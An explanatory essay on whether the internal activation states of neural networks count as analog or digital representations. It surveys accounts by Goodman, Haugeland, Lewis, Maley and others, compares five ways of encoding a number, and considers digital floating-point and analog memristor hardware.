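# Are the internal states of neural networks analog or digital representations?

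## What is being asked about a network's internal states?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by computing many intermediate lists of numbers. Computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers commonly call these lists representations because they carry information about something else, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, or which city the sentence mentions. An old distinction divides representations into analog and digital, and how it applies to these lists is an open question in the philosophy of mind and of computing. Anyone with access to a network can read every number in it, but philosophers dispute what would make those numbers analog or digital and whether real networks meet the conditions.

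The usual example of the distinction between analog and digital representation is a pair of thermometers. One has a column of coloured liquid that rises and falls in a glass tube, and the other displays numerals on a small screen. In the philosopher Corey Maley's version, from *Structural and Analog Representation*, a column 74 centimetres high represents 74 degrees Fahrenheit and one 73 centimetres high represents 73, so the column is taller when the temperature is higher. The numerals "74" and "73" are just different sequences of digits, and neither is a greater amount of anything. On a common seven-segment display, a rise from 70 to 71 degrees even reduces the lit area, because a 0 uses six bars and a 1 uses only two.

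An activation vector, one of a network's lists of numbers, resembles each thermometer in some way. Its numbers rise and fall by large or small amounts, as a column of liquid does. But a computer stores them as strings of ones and zeros, and a bigger number doesn't necessarily represent more of anything.

### Units, vectors and directions

Suppose a language model processes the sentence "The bath is warm." The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The initial embedding for "warm" is the same in any sentence. The network then refines it in steps according to the context (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

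Each step is a layer, and a layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, passes the total through a simple function and sends the result on. Training sets the weights through small adjustments over millions or billions of examples, and the weights then stay fixed while the model runs.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. In a language model, every token gets its own vector at every layer, and in large models these vectors have thousands of entries. A layer with only three units might output 2, 1 and 3 for "warm", giving the activation vector (2, 1, 3). These numbers are also the coordinates of a point. The layer's activation space is the set of all the points it could produce, with one dimension per number. A unit in the next layer with weights 0.5, −1 and 1 would compute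 the weighted sum 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3.

This multiply-and-add operation is called a dot product, and researchers also use it when they work with directions. A direction in activation space is an arrow that can be written as a list of numbers, such as (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one. Its dot product with (2, 1, 3) is 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6, which is how far the vector extends along the arrow. Recovering a value in this way is called a linear readout. Suppose "hot" in the same sentence yields (2.6, 1, 3.8) and "cool" yields (0.8, 1, 1.4). The readouts are 4.6 and 1.6. In this invented network, position along one direction rises with temperature, and two of the three units together represent the temperature, rather than any single unit.

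According to the linear representation hypothesis, directions of this kind occur in real networks, and pairs of words that differ in the same respect differ by roughly the same step in the space. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" should be parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) repeats this stock example before extending the analysis to words for parts and wholes.

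Linear readout also matters because a single unit can do it, so the next layer can easily access any information that a linear readout can recover. By contrast, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to determine whether a person is looking at a cat, but, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, the brain has to process those signals much further before a linear readout could detect the cat.

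Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers also compare the vectors of different tokens. This comparison, called attention, uses another dot product. If "bath" has the vector (1, 0, 2) and "The" has (−1, 2, 0), their dot products with the vector for "warm", (2, 1, 3), are 8 and 0, so the update to "warm" draws heavily on "bath" and hardly at all on "The". A real attention mechanism multiplies the vectors by learned weights before taking the dot products, then converts the results into proportions.

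The weights and the activation vectors are both lists of numbers, and both may represent something. The weights hold whatever the network has learned in general from its training data. The activation vectors change with each input, and in a transformer they pass from layer to layer along a channel called the residual stream. According to Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, anything the model represents about the particular sentence it is processing is in that stream. The analog-or-digital question is mostly about activation vectors because they vary with the input, as a thermometer's reading varies with the temperature while its glass tube stays the same.

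In the invented network, "cool", "warm" and "hot" lie in order along a direction, as heights lie in order along a thermometer's tube. Training could have produced a different layout, with "cool" and "hot" side by side and "warm" far from both. The network might still have worked, provided later layers treated each vector as a label and looked up what to do with it. Its states would then have been more like the numerals on a digital thermometer.

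### Vehicle, content, format and medium

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about, and the vehicle is what does the representing. Both thermometers have the same content, the temperature of the room, but the vehicle is a height in one and a pattern of lit bars in the other. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo write in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* that a vehicle includes only the physical properties to which the system, or its interpreter, is sensitive. The printed shapes and colours of a paper map are therefore part of its vehicle, but the type of paper is not. In a brain, firing rates are probably part of the vehicle, but the smell of the neurons is not.

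Format is how a system's vehicles are structured to carry content. A photograph of a politician and a written description of her face may be about the same person, but the photograph is better for finding her in a crowd and the description is better for drawing attention to a small scar. Format differs from the physical medium, which is the material the vehicles are made of. Replacing a thermometer's coloured alcohol with mercury changes its medium but not its format. Two people could change the format without changing the medium by using the tube as a signal, agreeing that liquid above a mark means "yes" and liquid below it means "no".

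Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* distinguishes medium from format by their dimensions. A medium has one dimension for each way it can vary. The format includes only the dimensions that the system's operations are sensitive to when they use the medium to represent. In the toy example, the readout along (0.6, 0, 0.8) multiplies the middle number by zero, so changing (2, 1, 3) to (2, 50, 3) would leave the readout at 3.6. For that readout, the middle number is part of the medium but not the format, like the type of paper under the map.

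Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo use a case from the study of animal behaviour to show why format matters even when content and vehicle are known. Female baboons keep track of a hierarchy in which whole families outrank one another and, within a family, younger adult sisters outrank older ones. It is fairly safe to say that the animals represent who dominates whom and that patterns of neural activity do the representing, but this leaves open how the brain organises the information. If the format resembles a list of sentences, one change of rank means rewriting a long series of entries, whereas in something like a family tree, moving one animal changes all her relations at once. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp favoured something like the tree, partly because a language-like format should have made baboons more capable at other tasks than they seem to be. Format also affects how a system goes wrong.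 A slight disturbance to a column of liquid produces a slight error in the reading, but one faulty bar on a screen can turn an 8 into a 0.

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo are wary of the words "analog" and "digital". These categories come from public objects such as clocks, pictures and sentences, which people make and interpret by convention, and the two philosophers doubt that they suit the inside of a brain or a network. They would rather describe a format by the values its vehicles can take and by how one vehicle's value limits another's. Their warning is fair, but if "analog" has a definition precise enough to test, one can still check whether an activation vector satisfies it without assuming that the vector resembles a public object such as a thermometer.

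### Whether, what and how

Disagreements about format are easy to confuse with disagreements about whether a network represents anything at all. Yetman (2025) takes up this more basic issue in *Representation in large language models*, asking whether representation-based processing partly drives what language models do. The answer depends heavily on what counts as representation. Baker and colleagues distinguish three standards. By the loosest, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement and every activation vector represents the network's input. A stricter standard requires information that could help the system towards its goals, in a form the system could use. The strictest requires that the system actually use it.

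Experimenters can test whether a network's internal state carries certain information and whether the network uses it. In an example that Millière and Buckner work through, the candidate is a state that represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Experimenters train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict this from the activation vectors, and check it on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information. Experimenters then erase that information to see whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong, and experiments of this kind have found that it does. Many philosophers also think a state must be capable of error to count as a representation, which requires more than having causes and effects.

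Even if a state represents something, we still have to determine what. The traditional example is a frog whose brain enters a certain state when a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does. The state could represent flies and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent flies-or-bees and never be wrong. Most theories decide by the state's function, meaning what evolution or training selected it for. Language models raise a further puzzle because they are trained largely on text. The vector (2, 1, 3) might represent the temperature of the bath, a fact about the word "warm", or only which words are likely to follow.

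This report is about the remaining question of what format a state has, given that it represents something. Answering the other two questions leaves this one open. A probe and an erasure experiment may show beyond reasonable doubt that a model represents a subject as plural, but the state could still be either a position on a scale or one of two labels. Similarly, Klein points out that a network may represent the branching structure of a sentence without its own states having branches, just as a picture of a graph is not a data structure on which a program can run graph operations. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley sets aside whether something is a representation and only classifies things that are already representations. The questions are not completely separate, because on Mallory's view one type of representation exists only where the system's operations use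 it. But they are separate enough that arguments about meaning and understanding cannot replace arguments about format.

Continuously varying activations are not enough to show that a network's internal states are analog, and running on digital chips is not enough to show that they are digital. Either conclusion could be true, but it would need further argument. The voltages in an ordinary digital computer also vary continuously, but Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo point out that the circuits downstream respond only to which of two ranges a voltage falls in. Nor does analog representation need continuity. On Maley's account, a watch is still analog when its second hand moves in ticks. Digital chips store each activation in a limited number of bits, but this is a fact about the medium and does not settle the format. Klein rejects a related argument, that language models merely do linear algebra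 and so cannot model thought, because the same reasoning would imply that no computer does linear algebra either, since underneath there are only logic gates. Discrete steps are also not enough to make a state digital. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) reserves the word "digit" for a state that belongs to one of finitely many types, which the system can reliably tell apart and string together in a definite order.

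### Who is asking

Much of the current argument appears in a 2026 special issue of the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. Its *Call for Papers* invited philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists to say how we should understand talk of representation in brains, AI systems, or both. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon (2026) report a marked lack of agreement about what "representation" means. Some of the papers concern content. Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, for example, argue that the states of language models have content that does not depend on human interpreters. Klein's paper concerns format. He holds that language models can represent complex structures in the world and in language, but that their internal formats are remarkably simple compared with ours.

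Some states may be analog and others digital, and some may be neither. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that networks trained on language can have both continuous and symbol-like representations. *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* argues that the brain's neural signals are neither continuous signals nor strings of digits, because they are graded like continuous signals but consist of separate spikes.

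The sharpest disagreement about format in the special issue is between Maley and Mallory. Maley argues that analog representation is the same thing as structural representation, in which relations among vehicles stand for relations among the things represented. On this view, a map is the same kind of representation as a liquid thermometer, only more complex. Mallory finds several formats in a single language model, some analog and some just arbitrary labels. Mallory also denies that an analog layout is a structural representation unless some operation in the network computes with it.

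## What makes a representation analog or digital?

Most philosophers who try to define "analog" hold either that analog representations vary smoothly, without jumps, or that they increase and decrease with the quantity they represent. A liquid thermometer meets both conditions. A watch with a ticking second hand meets only the latter, because it follows the time in steps. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, calls smooth variation the received view of the analog and argues that it is wrong.

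### Smooth variation and exact copying

Nelson Goodman started the philosophical debate with *Languages of Art* (1968), a book about pictures, musical scores and other symbols. His account depends on whether anyone could work out which symbol a mark is. For example, straight lines could be the symbols in a scheme where any difference in length makes a different symbol. No measurement could settle which symbol a line is, because infinitely many lengths fall within any measurement's margin of error. Goodman called a scheme dense if there is a third symbol between any two.

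Goodman contrasted density with finite differentiation. A scheme is finitely differentiated if, given any mark and any two symbols, it is theoretically possible to rule out at least one of the symbols, as with the ten digits. He called a system analog if its symbols and the things they stand for are both dense, and digital if it is differentiated throughout. A pressure gauge with a smoothly moving needle and no markings on its face would be analog.

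Read strictly, "theoretically possible" makes even the straight lines finitely differentiated, so nothing is analog. For any two particular lengths, say 10 cm and 10.001 cm, a good enough instrument could always show that a line is not one of them. We can be sure of finding two lengths that an instrument can't tell apart only if we choose the instrument first. The natural fix is to ask what the reader of the marks can tell apart in practice. Katz, whose view Maley surveys, holds that whether a system is analog or digital depends on how its user uses it, and that the user need not be a person. In a neural network, the user could be the next layer.

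In 1981, John Haugeland defined a digital device as one that has a set of types and procedures for writing and reading examples of each type. These procedures must be reliable and able to succeed completely under suitable conditions. For example, a person can copy the word "seventy" with complete success, but can only cut a stick to approximately 70 centimetres. In an analog device, reading and writing are approximate at best, like cutting the stick.

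### Numbers as amounts

In *Analog and Digital* (1971), David Lewis described two devices that he thought Goodman's definition misclassified. One is a variable resistor that feeds numbers into an electrical analog computer, with 137 ohms standing for 137. Its resistance could be set by a contact that slides smoothly along a wire, or by a switch that brings a certain number of 1-ohm resistors into the circuit. The switch has finitely many settings, which are easy to tell apart. On Goodman's account, replacing the sliding contact with the switch would therefore make the representation digital, but Lewis held that it would still be analog.

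His other device multiplies numbers by draining one container of fluid while filling another. To multiply 3 by 17, someone puts 3 grams of fluid in container X and 17 grams in container Y. X drains at a constant rate, say one gram a second, so it empties in three seconds. Meanwhile, fluid runs from a large reservoir into container Z at a rate proportional to the amount in Y, here 17 grams a second. Z ends up with 51 grams. The device works the same way with one-gram metal pellets instead of a liquid, and Lewis pointed out that even a liquid consists of molecules.

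Lewis still had to say what makes these devices analog. It is not enough that they represent numbers by physical magnitudes, because digital computers do that too. He imagined a machine with 36 voltages, where a positive voltage counts as the digit 1 and a negative voltage as 0. Together they spell out a binary numeral, which denotes the number

V = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2³⁵b₃₅

where each b is the 1 or 0 for one voltage. V is a physical magnitude, since its definition uses only voltages and ordinary arithmetic, but nobody would choose it as a basic quantity of physics. Lewis called a magnitude primitive if a good formulation of physics would have a basic term for it, and almost primitive if it has a simple definition in such terms. Resistance rounded to the nearest ohm is almost primitive. Analog representation, on his account, is the representation of numbers by primitive or almost primitive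 magnitudes. Lewis accepted that this was vague, because it relies on our ordinary standards for what makes a formulation good or a definition simple.

In a digital representation, the number represented depends arithmetically on several components, each of which takes only a few values, such as the two signs of a voltage or the ten positions of an odometer wheel. The components must also stay away from the boundaries between values, since a voltage near zero would not clearly be a 1 or a 0. Lewis invented a useless magnitude, a sum of logarithms of hyperbolic sines calculated from 36 voltages, to show that a representation could be neither analog nor digital.

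Maley developed Lewis's account but dropped the restriction to primitive and almost primitive magnitudes, which he considered too narrow. He quotes the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's slogan that analog representation is "representation of magnitudes, by magnitudes". On Maley's definition, a representation R of a quantity Q is analog if the amount of some property P of R specifies Q and P is a monotonic function of Q. Monotonic means that when Q goes up, P goes up or stays the same. The reverse is also allowed, so a thermometer whose liquid fell as the room got warmer would still be analog.

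The definition includes a resolution, r, to deal with small differences. The resolution of a ticking second hand is one second. If the hand has moved, time has passed, but a fraction of a second can pass while the hand stays still. The hand may also quiver after each tick, but differences in its position smaller than r don't represent differences in time. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley applies r to the content instead of the vehicle, so that the hand reflects an increase in time only if the increase is more than r. This is too strict if taken literally, because the hand moves between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, an increase of only 0.2 seconds. The defensible version is that the hand always moves when time increases by r or more.

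According to Maley, a digital computer represents a number through its numeral rather than its size. Suppose five volts stands for the digit 1 and zero volts for 0. Going from nine to ten changes the binary numeral from 1001 to 1010, so one voltage rises, another falls and the other two stay the same. In an analog computer, a single voltage would rise from nine volts to ten.

### Do steps make a device digital?

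A ticking second hand has sixty positions that anyone with normal eyesight can tell apart and read without error. It should therefore be digital by Goodman's and Haugeland's accounts, but people call a watch with hands analog whether the hands tick or sweep. An hourglass raises the same problem. It would be strange if replacing the sand with liquid made it a different kind of representation, since in both cases the amount at the bottom represents the time that has passed.

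Everyday usage is weak evidence about a technical term, so Maley looked at the machines that twentieth-century engineers called analog computers. Some contained a step-function generator, in which a rotating arm touched one wire after another, making the output voltage jump, for example from 9.6 to 7.5 and then to 2.1. Each voltage represented the number of the same size. This fits Maley's rule, because the voltage rises and falls with the number it represents. Engineers chose real jumps over smooth approximations because small errors in the approximations could add up as the computation ran. Other components approximated a smooth curve with a chain of straight segments.

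Defenders of the continuity view can reply that these parts were digital and the machines were hybrids. Haugeland responded this way to one of Lewis's examples, calling it "just as digital as a stack of silver dollars". Papayannopoulos, a more recent defender, similarly holds that two smoothly connected wheels would be analog, but wheels whose gear teeth made them move in steps would be digital. Maley objects that real hybrid computers needed converters, which took in a single voltage of, say, seven volts and put out four voltages representing the binary numeral 0111. A step-function generator needed no converter and could feed straight into the analog parts. This shows that the generator didn't use numerals, but it doesn't refute Haugeland, who never said that digital devices had to use them.

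Schonbein offers another defence, arguing that the engineering literature has long used "analog" to mean continuous and "digital" to mean discrete, although he allows that different accounts might suit different purposes. Maley quotes an engineer, Philbrick, who complained in 1961 that this usage was wrong because discrete machines could also be analogs of the things they modelled. But Philbrick also described it as the common usage, which supports Schonbein's claim about how most engineers used the words.

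The history is therefore better evidence that discrete analog representation is possible and useful than that everyone meant the same thing by "analog". Continuity and mirroring are separate properties, and both are worth knowing about. Goodman's and Haugeland's distinctions help explain why people can copy a text exactly but not a painting. But we can't use them to determine whether a representation's structure matches what it represents, because a smoothly varying quantity can represent things in a jumbled order.

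### Rules and lists

Maley gives the example of a thermometer with jumbled heights, which does not count as analog. Suppose a column of liquid 12 cm high represents 0 °C, 44 cm represents 1 °C and 5 cm represents 2 °C, with no pattern to the remaining heights. The mapping would technically preserve order if someone invented an ordering of heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. But Maley requires the natural order of the magnitudes, in which a greater height represents a greater temperature.

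A user would need a table with an entry for every height to read the jumbled thermometer, but needs only a rule to read an ordinary one. *On representing information* bases its distinction on this difference alone, so a code is digital if a list defines it and analog if a rule does. On this view, Maley's definition of analog representation is largely right but not general enough, and he is wrong to tie digital representation to numerals in which a digit's value depends on its place. Traffic lights are a good reason to doubt that tie, since most people would call three distinct signals digital even though they contain no numerals.

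Andrew Lee, Joshua Myers and Gabriel Rabin also give rules a central role. In their rulebound structure theory, whether a system is analog depends on how its vehicles get their interpretations, not on the vehicles or the contents alone. A system is analog when its interpretive rules map syntactic structure (relations among vehicles, such as one column being taller than another) onto semantic structure (relations among contents, such as one temperature being higher than another). The jumbled thermometer has both kinds of structure, but no rule connects them.

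The theory also allows representations to be more or less analog, which helps with mixed cases. On a fuel gauge, for example, the needle's angle might follow a rule over most of the dial, while one position at the end means "sensor fault". Under a yes-or-no definition, we would have to either ignore that position or say that the whole gauge isn't analog.

Maley lists this theory among those that require an isomorphism, a one-to-one match between vehicles and contents that preserves relations in both directions. He considers this requirement too strict. A thermometer that moves in one-centimetre steps from 0 to 100 has only 101 heights, but if temperature is continuous, it has infinitely many temperatures to represent.

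### Five ways to encode a number

Suppose a network has to represent the whole numbers from 0 to 99. Here are five ways to do it, with 37 as the example:

- **Size code.** One unit has an activation of 37.
- **Run code.** There are 99 units in a row. The first 37 are on and the other 62 are off.
- **One-unit code.** There are 100 units, one for each number, and only the unit for 37 is on.
- **Decimal code.** There are two units, each with ten possible levels from 0 to 9. Their activations are 3 and 7.
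- **Random code.** An engineer draws a list of 50 random numbers to stand for 37, another list to stand for 38, and so on, and keeps a table of which is which.

For this comparison, an activation counts as a quantity, like a voltage, regardless of how a computer stores it. Lewis and Maley discuss codes closely related to some of these, but most of the classifications below come from applying the definitions to new cases.

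| Code | Goodman | Haugeland | Lewis | Maley | *On representing information* | Lee, Myers and Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Digital | Digital if noise is low | Analog | Analog | Analog | Analog |
| Run | Digital | Digital | Analog, arguably both | Both | Analog | Analog |
| One-unit | Digital | Digital | Digital, loosely | Neither | Digital | Not analog |
| Decimal | Digital | Digital | Digital | Digital | Mixed | Partly analog |
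| Random | Digital | Digital | Neither | Neither | Digital | Not analog |

The size code resembles a thermometer, but it is digital for Goodman because it represents only 100 numbers and it is always possible in principle to tell one level from another. If the activations in between also represented fractions, without limit, the same unit would be analog. For Haugeland, whether the code is digital depends on noise. If noise shifts the activation by 0.1, the next layer can round it and recover the number every time, but if noise shifts it by 2, the next layer can't reliably tell 37 from 38, so reading becomes approximate and the code becomes analog. For Lewis and Maley, the code is analog in either case because a larger activation represents a larger number. On Maley's definition, noise only makes the resolution coarser.

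The run code is analog for the same reason as Lewis's switch. Turning on one more unit adds 1 to the total activation, just as switching in one more resistor adds an ohm. The total is also a sum of 99 on-off components, so the code technically meets Lewis's definition of digital representation too. But he described digital representation as using the many combinations of a few components, while the run code uses many components and only 100 of their roughly 6 × 10²⁹ possible on-off patterns.

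Maley considers an equivalent case, unary notation, in which four strokes stand for four. He accepts that it is both analog and digital but calls it a degenerate kind of digital representation. In decimal notation, the places after the point are worth a tenth, a hundredth and so on. In unary, every place is worth 1, because every power of 1 is 1, so it can't express fractions. Maley also suggests that one could require a digital notation to have a base greater than one. The run code would then be only analog.

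Whether the one-unit code is analog or digital depends on whether the order of the units matters. Exactly one unit is on for each number, so the vector for 38 isn't greater than the vector for 37 in any obvious way. The unit for 38 may come later in the list, but a programmer could shuffle the units, along with their connections, without changing the network's behavior. The position of a watch hand, by contrast, is a physical angle. If the units sat in a row on a circuit board and some component measured the distance to the active one, the code would be analog on Maley's view. Without such a component, the network needs a separate entry for each number, so the code is digital on the list-or-rule view. It also technically meets Lewis's definition of digital representation, since one can calculate the number by multiplying each unit's activation by its label and adding the results, but it doesn't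 fit the spirit of that definition well because the units never work in combination.

In the decimal code, going from 39 to 40 changes the activations from (3, 9) to (4, 0), so their total drops from 12 to 4 even though the number increases. Each unit on its own is still analog, because a higher activation represents a higher digit. Maley makes the same point about the voltages in digital computers, which he describes as digital representations with discrete analog parts. Lewis would also call the whole code digital, treating each unit as a component with few values, like an odometer wheel, though he doesn't say how many values count as few.

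The decimal code is harder for theories based on rules. A short rule interprets every pair of activations by multiplying the first by ten and adding the second. This rule uses structure, because (3, 7) and (7, 3) represent different numbers. If any rule from vehicle structure to content structure makes a code at least partly analog, then decimal numerals, which are supposed to be the standard example of digital representation, are partly analog. A theory that allows degrees can soften this result by ranking the decimal code as less analog than the size code. *On representing information* could treat written numerals as mixed, since a list gives the meanings of the ten digit shapes and a rule combines them. How to classify the code is less clear when the digits are graded activations, as they are here.

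The accounts classify the random code differently because they define "digital" differently. It is digital for Goodman and Haugeland because the vectors are far enough apart for the next layer to identify each one despite some noise. Lewis and Maley also require digits that combine to make a number, and the random code has none. It isn't analog for them either, because no simple magnitude grows with the number, and the vector for 37 is typically about as far from the vector for 38 as from the vector for 92. Any order assigned to the 100 vectors would be as artificial as the one for the jumbled thermometer. The vectors for 37 and 38 give no clue to the vector for 39, whereas two examples of the size code are enough to guess the rest.

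## Does running on a digital computer settle the question?

The comparison of the five codes treated an activation as a quantity, like a voltage. But on an ordinary chip, an activation of 37 is a pattern of bits, each of which is a high or a low voltage. Maley's definition requires a physical property of the vehicle that rises or falls steadily with the content, and a pattern of bits doesn't seem to have one. If so, no network on such a chip has analog representations, and we can know this without studying its activations.

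### An activation as a string of bits

Many language models use a number format called bfloat16, which has 16 bits. The first bit gives the sign, the next eight give an exponent and the last seven give a fraction. For ordinary positive numbers,

value = 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

where E and F are the whole numbers that the exponent and fraction bits spell out in binary. Between 1 and 2, E stays at 127, so neighbouring values lie 1/128 apart. The steps double in size at every power of two. Between 64 and 128 they are 1/2, and between 256 and 512 they are 2, so 257 has no pattern of its own.

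| Value | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | All 16 bits read as an integer | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 01111111 | 0000000 | 16,256 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 01111111 | 1000000 | 16,320 | 8 |
| 1.9921875 | 0 | 01111111 | 1111111 | 16,383 | 14 |
| 2 | 0 | 10000000 | 0000000 | 16,384 | 1 |

The integers in the table increase with the values, as they do for all positive numbers in this format, but this doesn't make the patterns analog. The integers come from reading the patterns as binary numerals, and they don't measure an amount of anything on the chip. If each 1 is a high voltage, the number of high voltages drops from 14 to 1 between the last two rows, although the value goes up.

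Ordering the patterns by their integers is also the kind of move Maley rules out with the jumbled thermometer, because the order comes from a convention for reading the bits. For negative numbers, the convention even gives the wrong order. Read as integers, the pattern for −2 is 49,152 and the pattern for −1 is 49,024, so the smaller number has the larger integer.

### When the physics does the computing

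*The physicality of representation* (Maley, 2021) gives a deeper reason to think that hardware matters. Cognitive scientists often follow David Marr in explaining an information-processing system at three levels. For a pocket calculator, the computational level describes what it works out, such as the sum of two numbers. The level of representation and algorithm describes how it does this, for example by adding binary digits and carrying. The implementation level describes the circuits. An engineer could replace the circuits and keep the algorithm, so the last two levels are largely independent. Maley argues that in an analog computer they collapse into one, because the physical magnitude is itself the representation.

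If seven volts stand for the number seven, he calls the voltage a first-order representation. Four voltages that encode 0111 are a second-order representation, because the voltages stand for numerals, and the numerals stand for seven only when someone or something interprets them in the right order and base.

The difference affects how each machine computes. Integration is like keeping a running total, such as working out how far a car has travelled from its changing speed. A digital computer may use the Runge-Kutta method, which divides time into short steps, estimates the rate of change four times for each step and uses a weighted average of the estimates to update the total. An electronic analog computer has a circuit whose output voltage is the integral of its input. According to Maley, this circuit doesn't follow the Runge-Kutta rule or any other. A mechanical analog computer integrates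 with a wheel that rests on a spinning disk and turns faster the further it is from the disk's centre. The wheel could be steel or oak, but Maley thinks any description of how the machine represents a quantity must mention positions and rotations.

By this standard, a network on an ordinary chip resembles the digital integrator. To compute a dot product, the chip's circuits multiply binary fractions, line up exponents, add digits and round the result. Maley contrasts digital machines with nerve cells such as stretch receptors, whose firing rate is a physical magnitude that increases when a heavier weight hangs from the muscle. A digital model of the cell would store the rate as a number in memory, and a higher rate would just be a different string of bits.

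### Can a number be a vehicle?

The natural reply is that format should be judged at the level of the network's own operations, which add, scale and compare vectors. No layer has a rule about the fifth bit of an activation. Some computers store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from others, and switching the order would rearrange the bits of every activation in memory without changing the network's output. If a vehicle includes only the properties to which a system is sensitive, then the vehicle at this level is the number, not its bits. In the invented network from earlier, the readout was 3.6 for "warm" and 4.6 for "hot", and 4.6 is greater than 3.6 however a computer stores them.

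Maley objects to a similar reply about analog computers. An electronic machine and a mechanical one might seem to represent 80 in the same way if we describe them abstractly enough to leave out the volts and the rotations. He argues that 80 is what the machines represent, not a representation, so this description doesn't tell us how they represent it. The parallel objection about networks is that the bits represent 3.6, so 3.6 can't be the vehicle.

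However, in Maley's account of second-order representation, voltages represent numerals, and the numerals represent a number. If a numeral can be the content of one representation and the vehicle of another, it is hard to see why an activation can't be both as well. The chain for an activation has one more link. Voltages represent digits, the digits represent 3.6, and 3.6 represents the temperature of the bath. Higher temperatures get larger numbers, so this last link preserves order even though the voltages don't. Maley could keep his current definition, which reserves the word "analog" for physical magnitudes, but the numbers would still preserve the order of the temperatures.

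Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo offer some support for the reply. They hold that voltages, firing rates and abacus beads can all realise the same computational state, and they apply this to AI systems as well as brains. They also observe that electronic circuits respond only to two ranges of voltage, but this is about the chip, whose basic vehicles have two values. It doesn't follow that an activation has only two values for the network running on the chip.

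Maley also appeals to how neuroscientists talk, but this evidence is mixed. He quotes Barack and Krakauer, who describe an approach that explains cognition through movements in a space of neural activity. He thinks that their description of the representations is also a description of the implementation. Yet in the quoted passage they call this account of representations "agnostic to implementational details", which fits the reply better than it fits the claim that the levels collapse.

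### Simulated thermometers

If numbers can be representational vehicles, even a digital thermometer may contain an analog representation, because its software may well hold a number that goes up with the temperature before the display turns it into numerals. Likewise, a digital simulation of an analog computer has a variable that rises and falls as the voltage in the real machine would. If the distinction put nearly every program on the analog side for this reason, it would be useless.

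The philosopher Marco Facchin describes a broad conception of structural representation, on which a program counts as a structural representation if its states and operations map onto those of the process it represents. A shop's inventory program counts because subtracting from a total corresponds to selling goods. Maley objects that virtually any program would count, since virtually everything a program represents has some structure.

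The reply therefore needs a stricter condition. The values must preserve the order of the contents, and the system must treat the values as amounts. Many numbers in computers fail this test. Customer number 5,121, for example, doesn't represent more of anything than customer number 5,120. Token indices in language models fail it too. Software replaces each token with its index in the vocabulary, and the model uses the index only to look up an embedding, so tokens 5,120 and 5,121 may have nothing in common. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, classifies some tokenisation methods as purely nominal, meaning that the system of vehicles has no meaningful structural relationship to the contents. The same chip can hold both these indices and activations that work as amounts, so the difference can't come from the chip.

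We still have to accept that a digital thermometer may be analog in its software and digital in its display. This is tolerable, because people who call it digital usually mean the display. But "analog" would then describe a vehicle at a certain level rather than a whole device, and we could infer less from the label about how the hardware fails. If an electrical fault flips the first exponent bit of a bfloat16 activation of 1, the activation becomes infinity. The same fault turns 2 into 0. If an experimenter instead raises the activation from 1 by 1/128, a unit that receives it through a weight of 0.5 gets only 1/256 more input. The network responds to a small change in the number much as a gauge would, but changing one bit can be as disruptive as a wrong digit in a numeral.

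### The same weights on analog hardware

Engineers can also run networks on hardware that computes with physical magnitudes. One such component is the memristor, which has an adjustable resistance that it keeps after the power goes off. In a memristor array, rows of wires cross columns of wires, with a memristor at each crossing. The inputs are voltages on the rows, and the weights are the memristors' conductances, which measure how easily current passes through them. The current through each memristor equals its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up to the dot product of the inputs and that column's weights.

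The earlier unit has weights 0.5, −1 and 1 and inputs 2, 1 and 3. Conductances can't be negative, so an engineer can put the positive and negative weights in separate columns and subtract one current from the other. With inputs in volts and conductances in thousandths of a siemens, the positive column carries 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4 milliamperes and the negative column carries 1 × 1 = 1 milliampere. The difference is 3, as it would be on a digital chip, but the array gets it without adding digits. Many designs then convert the result into bits for the next stage, which makes them hybrids in Maley's sense.

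Suppose an array ran a whole network without converters and gave the same answers as a digital chip, apart from some noise. If the hardware determined whether representations were analog or digital, moving the weights from one machine to the other would change the format of everything the network represents. Maley could accept this, since he already holds that digital and analog integrators represent numbers differently while computing the same function. He would be right about how each machine represents its activations, but the move would not change how those activations relate to the temperature of the bath. If "cool", "warm" and "hot" lay in order on the digital chip, they would still lie in order on the array.

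Analog hardware doesn't guarantee analog representation either. An analog array could run a network that uses the random code. Each voltage would be an analog representation of one activation, because the hardware makes a higher voltage mean a larger activation. But the lists of activations for 37, 38 and 39 would be as jumbled as before, because training or design, not the hardware, determines how activations relate to what the network represents.

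### How coarse can an activation be?

On Maley's account, a chip with few bits per number can't undermine analog representation through coarseness alone, because coarser activations only change the resolution. His definition has a single resolution, r, while the steps between bfloat16 values grow with the size of the value, so one would have to set r by the largest step in use or let it vary, neither of which affects the order of the values.

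Maley says that a photograph with only 16 grey levels is still analog, and four bits also allow 16 levels. Suppose a four-bit activation represents the numbers from 0 to 99 with equally spaced levels, 6.6 apart. Then 37 and 38 both round to 39.6, while 50 rounds to 52.8. Rounding can give close numbers the same value, but it never reverses their order.

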